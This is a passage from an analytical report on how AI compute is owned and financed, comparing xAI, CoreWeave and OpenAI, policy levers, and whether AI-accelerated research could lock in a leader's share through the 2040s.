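
Dean (2025) estimated both in the compute forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario. The cost is the total cost of ownership, which normally includes the chip, building, power equipment and running costs.

| End of year | World stock | 5% of it | Cost per H100e | Price of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million H100e | 200,000 | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 18 million | 900,000 | $25,000 | $22.5 billion |
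| 2027 | 100 million | 5 million | $15,000 | $75 billion |

Dean published the forecast in April 2025, so the last two rows were projections. Later figures allow a rough check on each row:

- **2023:** Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million H100e, which would put the price at $4 billion. But they leave out older chips and most makers other than Nvidia and Google, so the true figure is probably somewhere between $4 billion and $10 billion.
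- **2025:** The stock reached about 20 million H100e, so 5% would have cost $25 billion at Dean's unit cost. Construction costs give a slightly higher figure. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and can hold about 1.25 million H100e of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A million H100e would therefore need 0.8 GW and cost about $30 billion.
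- **2027:** If the stock grows 2.6-fold in both 2026 and 2027, it will reach 135 million H100e. At Dean's unit cost, 5% would then cost about $100 billion.

In Dean's figures, the cost per H100e falls by 70% between 2023 and 2027, but the total stock grows 25-fold, so a fixed share of that stock costs 7.5 times as much in 2027 as in 2023.

Arriving late does not make the hardware more expensive overall. A firm that bought 5% at the end of 2025 would have to keep buying to hold its share. With Dean's figures for 2026 (40 million H100e at $20,000 each), it would have spent about $90 billion by the end of 2027:

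$22.5 billion + 1.1 million × $20,000 + 3 million × $15,000 = $89.5 billion

A firm that waited until 2027 would pay $75 billion for the same share. But it would miss the two years of revenue that the early buyer would have earned from its chips, and it would need 5 million of the 60 million H100e that Dean expects chipmakers to produce that year.

To keep a 5% share of the world's compute, a holder would need to spend roughly 5% of the world total for AI chips and data centres every year, or about $50 billion a year at the 2026 level.

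### Who has the advantage

| Input | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| Money | Incumbents |
| Chips | Incumbents, though less than in 2024 |
| Power and sites | Firms that already have power, or can build quickly |
| Staff | Neither side clearly |
| A use that pays | Entrants when the use is new |

**Money.** Google can pay for many of its chips out of advertising profits, while most newcomers have to raise the money from investors or lenders. CoreWeave's net interest in the third quarter of 2026 was about 7% of its debt at an annual rate. At that rate, a newcomer that borrowed the whole $75 billion would pay more than $5 billion a year in interest. Investors have provided such sums to OpenAI and Anthropic, but hardly anyone else could raise them.

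**Chips.** Epoch AI cites a January 2025 press report that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems. At about $37,000 a chip, $10 billion buys up to 270,000 chips, the equivalent of 680,000 H100s. That is more computing power than xAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. Some of the customers later cancelled or delayed orders because the systems overheated.

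**Power and sites.** *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening an American site a year late reduced its value by $543 million, while doubling electricity prices reduced it by $441 million. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, but it is easy to see why delay is expensive, since chips earn no revenue until they have power.

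Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five, which helps companies that already have sites and grid connections. But a newcomer that builds quickly can overcome much of this disadvantage. Developers can also generate their own power on site while they wait for a grid connection.

**Staff.** There is little good evidence on whether the need for skilled staff gives incumbents an advantage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, counts talent among the advantages of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But skilled people can leave. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

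**A new large holder of compute would need a profitable use for it.** Demand matters more than location. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%, while moving it from the United States to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the best location they studied, adds only 3.5%. Incumbents have search, advertising and cloud customers. Newcomers have done best where there was a new use, such as chatbots.

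It is uncertain how quickly that revenue repays the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100 MW Blackwell site earns nearly $200 million a month, so its revenue would match the $3.8 billion building cost in about 19 months. But the investor Jim Chanos calculated CoreWeave's annual revenue at only $9.2 million per megawatt, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). At that rate, a 100 MW site would earn $77 million a month and take over four years to match the building cost, before any running costs or interest. Chips typically last three to six years. CoreWeave's older chips and contracts explain part of the gap, but a lender would be wise to start from the lower revenue figure.

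### What large buyers gain from scale

Big customers get discounts on chips, but they save more by designing their own. Dean estimates that Google spent $22 billion on AI servers in 2024 and gained the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, at $22,000 each. Microsoft, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, paid about $39,000 for the same computing power. Dean expected the gap to narrow in 2025, with Google paying $20,000 and Microsoft $23,000, because Nvidia's newer chips offered more computing power for the money.

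The gap is wider for the chips alone. Epoch AI's figures imply a cost of about $4,400 per H100e for Google's TPU v6e and $14,600 for Nvidia's B200. The TPU figure excludes Google's design costs, which are largely the same however many chips it makes. A design programme that cost $2 billion a year and saved $10,000 per H100e would break even at 200,000 H100e a year. Google added about 2 million H100e of TPUs in 2025, so the programme would have cost it about $1,000 per H100e. For a start-up that needed 20,000 H100e a year, it would cost $100,000 per H100e.

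A chip programme therefore makes sense for a firm with 5% of the world's compute, but a smaller firm would find it hard to reach that share through one. OpenAI is large enough to try. According to Dean, by early 2025 it had hired TPU designers from Google and was planning its own chip. Google has begun selling TPUs to Anthropic, so other firms can now get some of the benefit without designing their own chips.

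Long supply contracts also favour large buyers, because manufacturers prefer to expand for customers that can commit years ahead. Memory is particularly hard for latecomers to get, because it is nearly sold out through 2028. Epoch AI finds that memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips. Companies that design their own chips can also run short of them. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who says that a shortage of its own TPUs forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips.

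### How a newcomer can grow without being rich

Renting is the easiest way for a newcomer to get compute, but one that wants to own chips can borrow against them. The lender usually also wants a customer's long-term contract as security, because chips lose value quickly.

Suppose a firm buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million of the price at 8% over four years. It owes about $242 million a year. If a customer has promised to pay $350 million a year for four years, the firm has $108 million a year left for running costs and profit. But if the customer fails after two years and the firm can re-rent the chips for only half as much, it receives $175 million a year and cannot pay the lender. Lenders therefore look closely at the customer, and a newcomer can borrow far more easily with a contract from Microsoft than with contracts from a hundred start-ups.

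When chips are scarce, customers sometimes also pay in advance to be sure of getting some, which gives the newcomer an interest-free loan.

Chipmakers have reasons to help a new buyer. Five customers account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Google and Amazon also make chips that compete with Nvidia's. More buyers would make Nvidia less dependent on its largest customers, and it has invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips. AMD went further to win OpenAI as a large customer. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of chips and gave it the right to buy up to about 10% of AMD for a nominal price if the companies meet certain targets.

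These arrangements let a newcomer enter at a scale that otherwise only a very large company could finance, but they leave it owing a great deal to its lenders, customers and suppliers.

### Three routes

| | xAI | CoreWeave | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2025 | 0.55 million H100e, owned | 0.85 million H100e, owned | 1.74 million H100e, rented |
| Main source of money | Investors, later SpaceX | Debt backed by customers' contracts | Investors and sales |
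| Depends most on | Nvidia | Nvidia and a few large customers | Cloud companies |

#### xAI builds for itself

In 2024 xAI, then a year old, turned an empty factory in Memphis into the Colossus data center, installing the first 100,000 chips in 122 days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major American project normally takes about two years from approval to first operation. xAI saved time by using an existing building and by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

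Money was the other requirement. xAI raised about $12 billion from investors in 2024, and Dean estimates that it spent $7 billion on AI servers that year.

xAI then grew more slowly than Dean expected. The forecast had it spending $30 billion in 2025 and adding 1.3 million H100e, more than twice its whole fleet at the end of the year by Epoch AI's estimate. With Colossus 2 now at 1.5 million, xAI has about 1.8 million H100e, more than three times as much as at the end of 2025. If the world's stock reaches about 52 million by the end of 2026, xAI's share will have gone from 2.8% to only about 3.4%.

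xAI's history shows that a new firm can build one of the world's largest data centres within two years if it has a very rich backer. It needed little from the cloud giants, although it rented some compute from Oracle at first. It relied on Nvidia for its chips, and SpaceX now owns the company. Since SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a site built for xAI's own models also earns money from a competitor's.

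#### CoreWeave builds to rent out

After moving from cryptocurrency mining to renting out Nvidia chips, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023 with its chips as security. It listed on the stock market in March 2025. CoreWeave (2026) reported these results for the third quarter of 2026:

| | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion (up 168% in a year) |
| Operating income | $207 million |
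| Net interest | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Signed future revenue (backlog) | $132.5 billion |
| Active power | over 1.7 GW |

CoreWeave has doubled its active power since the start of 2026. Allowing for better chips, its computing power has probably grown about as fast as the world's, so it should still hold a little over 4% of the total. To keep up, it plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times its expected revenue.

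Most of that money has to come from other people. CoreWeave owes about $47 billion, while International Business Times put its market value at about $32 billion in November 2026. The company expects $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that prepayments and partners such as Nvidia should fund most of its 2027 spending. CoreWeave's managers have said the parent company will not take on more unsecured debt through 2027 at current interest rates.

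Investors disagree about whether this can last. Chanos, who is betting that the shares will fall, says CoreWeave earns only 2% to 3% a year before tax on the money invested in it. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls the company "a structurally challenged business". The return is low partly because CoreWeave is growing fast and pays for chips and buildings before they earn anything. Demand is also strong. The company raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and rents for its older chips rose 30% to 50%. Even so, it does not expect to make a profit until 2028, and a fall in rents before then would put it in serious trouble.

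CoreWeave shows that a firm can become a large owner of compute mainly by borrowing. But it has depended heavily on the incumbents it competes with, above all Microsoft. Its customers now include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan facility, its first for shorter customer contracts. Shorter contracts could help it serve smaller customers, but they give lenders less security.

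#### OpenAI rents first

OpenAI got its early compute from Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft supplied computing cheaply and gained a share of OpenAI's future revenue. The AI Now Institute put that share at 20% in 2025. The exclusive arrangement ended in January 2025, the month OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

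The first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that its 147 MW first phase took 13 months and that the site had about 100,000 chips by December. OpenAI has also signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon, so it depends less on any single provider, though it still rents almost all its compute.

OpenAI wants to go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, building the extra 10 GW would cost about $380 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so it could not buy that much capacity outright. It can rent the capacity because landlords and their lenders pay up front and recover the money over several years.

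Dean predicted that OpenAI's share of use would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027 if it remained the leading developer. If OpenAI had 12 GW, it would hold 19% of Dean's world total of 62 GW, but that total now looks too low. Europe 2031 puts world capacity at 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure for 2025, so OpenAI's share would probably be well below 19%.

Dean also expected the leading AI company to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, for about $90 billion. OpenAI does not yet own anywhere near that much, but its experience shows that a newcomer can quickly become the largest user by renting.

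### Do the cloud companies win either way?

The AI Now Institute argues that large technology companies can safely gamble on AI because "the house always wins". Its argument has three parts:

1. Developers need so much compute that they have to rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
2. If compute stays scarce, the cloud companies control the supply. If models become more efficient, serving each customer costs less and people use AI more.
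3. The same companies also own the software, search engines and advertising networks through which AI reaches customers, so they profit even if models themselves become cheap and interchangeable.

Share price moves in January 2025 gave this view some support. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match OpenAI's at much lower cost, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Shares in Amazon and Meta rose, presumably because investors thought cheaper models would help companies that use them.

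The argument leaves out a third possibility, in which demand falls well short of what the cloud companies have built for. They would own rapidly ageing chips and owe rent on empty buildings. Companies with other profitable businesses would probably survive, but they might stop buying, and a newcomer could then get chips and sites cheaply.

Tenants may also leave. AI Now wrote in 2025 that there was little market demand for AI and that OpenAI was unlikely to make much money from ChatGPT's users. Demand has since grown enormously. This helps the cloud companies in the short run, because their tenants rent more, but in the long run it gives tenants enough money to order their own chips, as Anthropic has done with its $21 billion of TPUs. Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX now rent out AI chips too, so tenants can bargain harder.

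Profiting from AI is also different from holding a share of compute. Microsoft could earn billions from its stake in OpenAI even if OpenAI rented most of its machines from other companies. AI Now's case is convincing for the next few years, when even the richest tenants will rent most of their compute. It is much weaker for the 2040s, because it assumes that successful tenants will keep renting for two decades.

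### What governments can change

Governments can influence how concentrated compute is, which firms hold it and which countries host it. Most policies affect one of these much more than the others.

| Policy | Concentration among owners | Turnover | Host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Small, uncertain effect | Fewer Chinese entrants | Large effect |
| State-funded compute | Slightly lower | Higher if the state backs a new owner | Large effect |
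| Break-ups | Lower | Little direct effect | Little effect |
| Merger and contract rules | Small effect at first | Higher | Little effect |
| Limits on power | Likely to stay high | Lower | Large effect if countries differ |
| Limits on training | Little direct effect | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

#### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence even for Nvidia's weaker H20. Epoch AI estimates that H20 sales fell from about 362,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third.

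Controls like these make it harder for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to become top owners, which protects the American leaders. The controls also create a market for Chinese chipmakers. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Huawei's AI chips added about 530,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, up from 180,000 in 2024. If Huawei catches up by the 2040s, the controls will have helped produce a new supplier and perhaps some very large new owners.

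Dean guesses that Chinese companies also use about half of the compute outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Export controls can therefore move the machines to another country without changing who uses them. They are also easy to reverse. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20.

#### State-funded compute

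The largest Gulf state funds manage hundreds of billions of dollars each, so they could afford 5% of the world's compute. The UAE ranks first of ten countries in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues because a typical project there takes about 22 months. But that ranking leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. The UAE falls to sixth in their scenario for a long war, which includes delays and expensive insurance.

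A country can host machines without being their main user. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi would increase the UAE's capacity and also serve an American developer. A Gulf company that owned the chips and decided who got them would have a larger effect on turnover among large holders, because it would be a new one.

The European Union has money but has been slow. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest in building AI "gigafactories", its name for very large computing centres. A year later, nobody had started construction. Subsidies are an expensive way to make up for slow approvals. A typical German project takes 18 months longer than an American one, and in the model a delay of that length costs an American 100 MW site $877 million. At that rate, Germany would have to pay almost $9 billion per gigawatt to offset the delay, so speeding up grid connections would be a much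 better use of its effort.

#### Competition policy

Breaking up a large owner reduces concentration immediately. If a court split Google's 25% share into two equal companies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for owners would fall from roughly 1,240 to 930. But both companies would come from an existing leader, so this would hardly count as turnover.

Rules on mergers and contracts matter more for newcomers. A regulator that stops a leading company from buying an AI lab like DeepMind keeps a possible rival independent. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch providers. A ban on exclusive deals would make it easier for a new cloud company to win large customers, and it could borrow against their contracts to buy chips.

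Antitrust cases about other markets can also affect who holds compute. In 2024 an American court found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, which pays for much of its compute. The judge decided in 2025 not to make Google sell its Chrome browser. A harsher penalty that reduced its search profits could have weakened its position in compute, even if it didn't cover AI chips. The indirect effects of such cases may matter most, as with the cases against IBM.

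#### Limits on power and training

Limits on new data centres mostly protect firms that already have some. When investors worried in November 2026 that the American midterm results could slow construction, a Cantor Fitzgerald analyst replied that CoreWeave might benefit because scarcity would make its existing capacity more valuable, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026).

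Under such limits, newcomers would gain little when old chips are replaced, because the incumbents would still own the buildings and grid connections and could install new chips there. A newcomer would have to buy or lease a site from one of them. If only one country imposed the limits, a newcomer could build elsewhere instead, and the limits would mainly affect which country hosts the machines.

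Limits on training affect the developers who use compute before they affect the owners of the chips. A cap on the size of training runs would stop the leading developers from getting further ahead by using more compute, which could help smaller ones catch up. A licence that costs every developer the same amount would instead favour large developers, who can afford it more easily. Neither rule would directly take chips from their owners, who could still use them to run finished models or rent them out for other work.

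## Whether advanced AI would fix the shares before the 2040s

The base rates for leading firms come from a time when people did the research and most of the work. If AI took over both before the 2040s, a developer with more compute could use it to build better AI, which could earn the money to buy still more compute. Whoever led at that point might then stay ahead permanently, and the histories of IBM and Google would be a poor guide to the 2040s.

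### How a lead could feed on itself

The loop has four steps:

1. A developer with more compute trains larger models and runs more experiments.
2. Customers pay more for the better models that result, and those models do more of the research for the next generation.
3. The research gets more out of each chip, while revenue and hopeful investors pay for more chips.
4. The developer goes back to the first step with more compute than before.

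*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes it as self-evident that AI firms buy more chips as their models improve, though outside investment still pays for most of their spending. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, faster than the world's stock of compute.

Compute has also begun to provide research help directly. According to an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, interviewed in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks only a few dozen top human researchers may be behind today's biggest advances. If AI could match them, a firm could run thousands or millions of copies, and the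 size of its research staff would depend on how many chips it had.

Experiments need chips too. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If experiments turn out to limit the pace of research, a million AI researchers would achieve little without more chips to test their ideas on. That would slow the loop for everyone but also make a large fleet of chips more valuable, because a small rival could not catch up by having better ideas.

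### When the leader's share rises

The loop raises the leader's share only if everyone else's compute grows more slowly. This is easiest to follow through the odds, meaning a firm's compute divided by everyone else's:

new odds = old odds × (firm's growth ÷ everyone else's growth)

A firm with 10% of the world's compute has odds of 1 to 9. If its compute grows 3.5-fold a year while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold, its odds rise by a factor of 1.4 each year. The growth rates in this table are invented.

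| | Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's | Leader's share after five years | World compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up | 3.5× | 2.5× | 37% | 140× |
| Everyone speeds up | 3.5× | 3.5× | 10% | 525× |
| Rivals match the leader after two years | 3.5× | 2.5×, then 3.5× | 18% | 294× |

AI adds the most compute in the second row, but it doesn't raise the leader's share there. Epoch AI's GATE model doesn't help identify which firms would gain because, as Potlogea and Ho note, it leaves out market power.

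A company's revenue can also grow either because it takes a larger share of the market or because the whole market grows. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026. Part of that growth came from taking market share. Todd points out that this can't continue once Anthropic has most of the market, so its growth may then fall towards OpenAI's slower rate unless the whole market grows faster.

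### What could break the loop

**Ideas spread between AI companies** because researchers change jobs and rivals learn a good deal just from seeing that something works. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. So Anthropic thinks that others could copy at least some of its work, but that it can keep that work secret for a while.

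Copying may help small rivals less than large ones. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for basic training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. At those rates, the gains after five years would be about 98-fold at the largest scale and 8-fold at small scale. A leaked idea could therefore help a firm much more if it already has a huge amount of compute.

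**Rivals can rent the leader's models.** A developer that sells access to its AI also sells research help to its competitors, but it can keep its newest models to itself. METR's report describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best model available to them said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports are unreliable, but if the ratio is about right, a rival with only the older model would get half as much help.

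**Suppliers can raise their prices.** Suppose buyers spend $100 billion on a fixed supply of chips, including $10 billion from the leader. If the leader doubles its budget, total spending rises to $110 billion and prices rise by 10%. The leader's share of the chips then grows from 10% to 18%, rather than to 20%. If every buyer doubles its budget, prices double, nobody gets any more chips, and the profits of AI go to the makers of chips and memory.

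**States can intervene.** If one company pulled far ahead, governments would have a strong reason to use their powers over chips, electricity and mergers. Opposition from residents matters too. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

**A new technique can make existing chips less useful.** If the technique needed a new kind of chip and the total stock kept tripling each year, an owner that held 25% of the stock and bought none of the new chips would hold about 8% a year later. But a rich leader would probably buy the new chips and put them in its existing buildings.

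Rented models and leaked ideas are the most convincing of these objections because they don't depend on a political decision or a scientific surprise. They make a permanent lead much less likely, but a lead of a year or two can still matter a lot. In the third row of the table, the leader's share nearly doubles even though its rivals catch up completely.

### Capital after human-level AI

Some writers argue that money will matter more once AI can do what skilled people do. A rich company can't easily turn money into good research today, because it has to recognise talented people, persuade them to join and promote the right ones. A start-up whose employees own shares may also get far more out of each employee. With human-level AI, the rich company could buy the same research by the hour. AI workers might also coordinate better than people, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of being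 large.

Start-ups would lose some of their protection too. At present, Google would have to assign scarce engineers to copy every promising new product. If engineering were nearly free, Google could copy them all and sell the copies to its existing customers before the start-ups had found customers of their own.

The usual reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, though they were far smaller and Google had all these advantages. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the company owned DeepMind, designed its own chips and had billions of users.

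The reply is good evidence that resources alone don't produce the best AI, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI was also well funded, since Microsoft backed it and investors soon valued it at about $150 billion. And if Google fell behind because of bureaucracy and poor incentives, AI workers might fix those problems.

Google is the largest owner of compute even though it fell behind in chatbots, so the example supports the other side on who holds compute.

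### Is AI speeding up its own research?

In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on AI's role in its own work. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent said they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic accepts that these figures probably overstate the gain. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

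The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on confidential data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports their tentative estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

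The 1.9 is less certain than it looks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so messier work may not have sped up as much. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR also considered whether Anthropic had understated its earlier progress.

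Other causes have contributed to faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

AI still does little research on its own. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026). Even among research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, models completed only 86% without help, according to OpenAI's internal records, which Naam cites in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models try to improve on the record in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already refined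 the record many times, and the models made only small contributions.

These findings are fairly consistent. An assistant that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher a lot of time, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to this kind of assistance.

#### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues asked when progress would keep accelerating even if a developer added no staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

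return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point adds about 15% to research effort:

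1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8:

4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, well short of 15%, and they think the fourfold gain is too high. In METR's survey of technical workers elsewhere, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. The loop would then have to be about three to seven times as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimates five to ten times.

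The newest figures reported by Anthropic's staff are much higher. If productivity doubled within a few months and the newer model scored no more than five points above the older one, the gain would reach 15% a point (1.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2). But informal polls are weak evidence, and total research output rises by less than staff productivity because research also needs compute. METR (2026), a note on the paper by two of its authors, calls the paper's calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

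The 15% threshold is also the wrong test for shares of compute. Cunningham and colleagues left the revenue loop out of this calculation, although developers buy chips with revenue. Even a weak loop can raise a leader's share for years if only the leader benefits from it, while a self-sustaining loop might change the ranking very little if every large developer had one at the same time.

### When advanced AI might arrive

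Forecasts for advanced AI run from 2027 to about 2060, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. The earliest date comes from Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The latest comes from a 2025 conversation between Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite forecasts by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and by a panel that METR surveyed.

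| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2026 | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning | March 2028 |
| Clark, 2026 | An AI able to build its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's panel, 2025 | Growth in effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) triples | by 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
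| Barnett, 2025 | The economy grows more than 5% a year for several years | 2035–2040 |
| Barnett, 2025 | The economy grows more than 30% a year | about 2045 or slightly later |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI can do any job that a person could do remotely | about 2055 |
| Erdil, 2025 | The economy grows more than 5% a year for several years | 2055–2060 |

Barnett's two dates fall on either side of the early 2040s, although both are based on the same view of the technology. He was only 70% to 80% sure that human-level AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. Clark's and Erdil's forecasts could both be right, since an AI might be able to build its successor and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

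Clark works for a company that gains if investors believe him, and OpenAI's date is a goal. The 2025 forecasts are old, and Erdil had already cut his estimate for remote work from 40 years to 30 because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. The evidence since those forecasts has mostly favoured the earlier dates, at least for AI research.

For the shares of compute in the 2040s, the date matters because it determines how many years of ordinary competition come first. The largest owner of compute may have a 30% to 75% chance of still leading after 20 years. Assuming a steady rate of loss, and that advanced AI then freezes the ranking completely, the chance that today's largest owner is the one on top at that moment is:

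| Ranking freezes in | Years from 2026 | Chance that today's largest owner leads |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 89–97% |
| 2038 | 12 | 49–84% |
| 2046 or later | 20 or more | 30–75% or lower |

The result of a change by 2030 would already be in place when the 2040s began, while a change after 2045 would come too late to affect most of the decade. The first row is probably too favourable to Google. The developers that rent most of their chips are the ones whose research is visibly speeding up, so the loop could change which companies own the most chips before it fixed their shares. If Anthropic's compute grew 1.4 times as fast as everyone else's each year, its share of use would rise from 7.4% to about 30% in five years, and it could by then afford to own much of what it used.

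An early winner would also have to replace its whole fleet two or three times before the mid-2040s, so it would need to keep its advantage throughout the 2030s. A change between 2035 and 2045 is the hardest case to forecast, because the shares could still be moving quickly in the 2040s.

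## Forecasts of who will hold compute

No one appears to have published a forecast of which firms will hold the world's compute in the 2040s. The most detailed firm-level forecast stops at the end of 2027, and the regional ones stop in 2031. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check, and their errors suggest how quickly shares of compute can change.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast also predicts who will own and use the compute. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI overtakes human researchers within three years. Dean considers his figures for total compute and its distribution fairly independent of the rest of the scenario.

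Dean started from the spending that each company had announced for 2025 and estimated how much of it would buy AI servers. Microsoft had announced $80 billion. About 55% of its spending had gone on AI servers in 2024, and Dean expected 70% in 2025. At $23,000 per H100e, that would buy:

$80 billion × 70% ÷ $23,000 ≈ 2.4 million H100e

He did the same for Google, Amazon and Meta. For xAI he used the company's own figure of about $30 billion for AI servers.

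Dean relied much more on judgement to forecast the shares for the end of 2027. He thought Microsoft would expand quickly to serve OpenAI, and Amazon to serve Anthropic. He expected Google to grow more slowly because it already had plenty of compute. He doubted that Meta's mostly open-source models would earn enough to justify building at the same pace.

| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
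|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| The leading AI company | none | 6% |
| Other US owners, including Oracle and CoreWeave | 18% | 9% |
| Four large Chinese companies | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

Amazon's 16% is the remainder after subtracting the other shares. "The leading AI company" means whichever developer is ahead by then, and Dean used OpenAI as his example. In this forecast, Google loses its lead within three years and no single firm replaces it.

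### How the owners' shares have turned out

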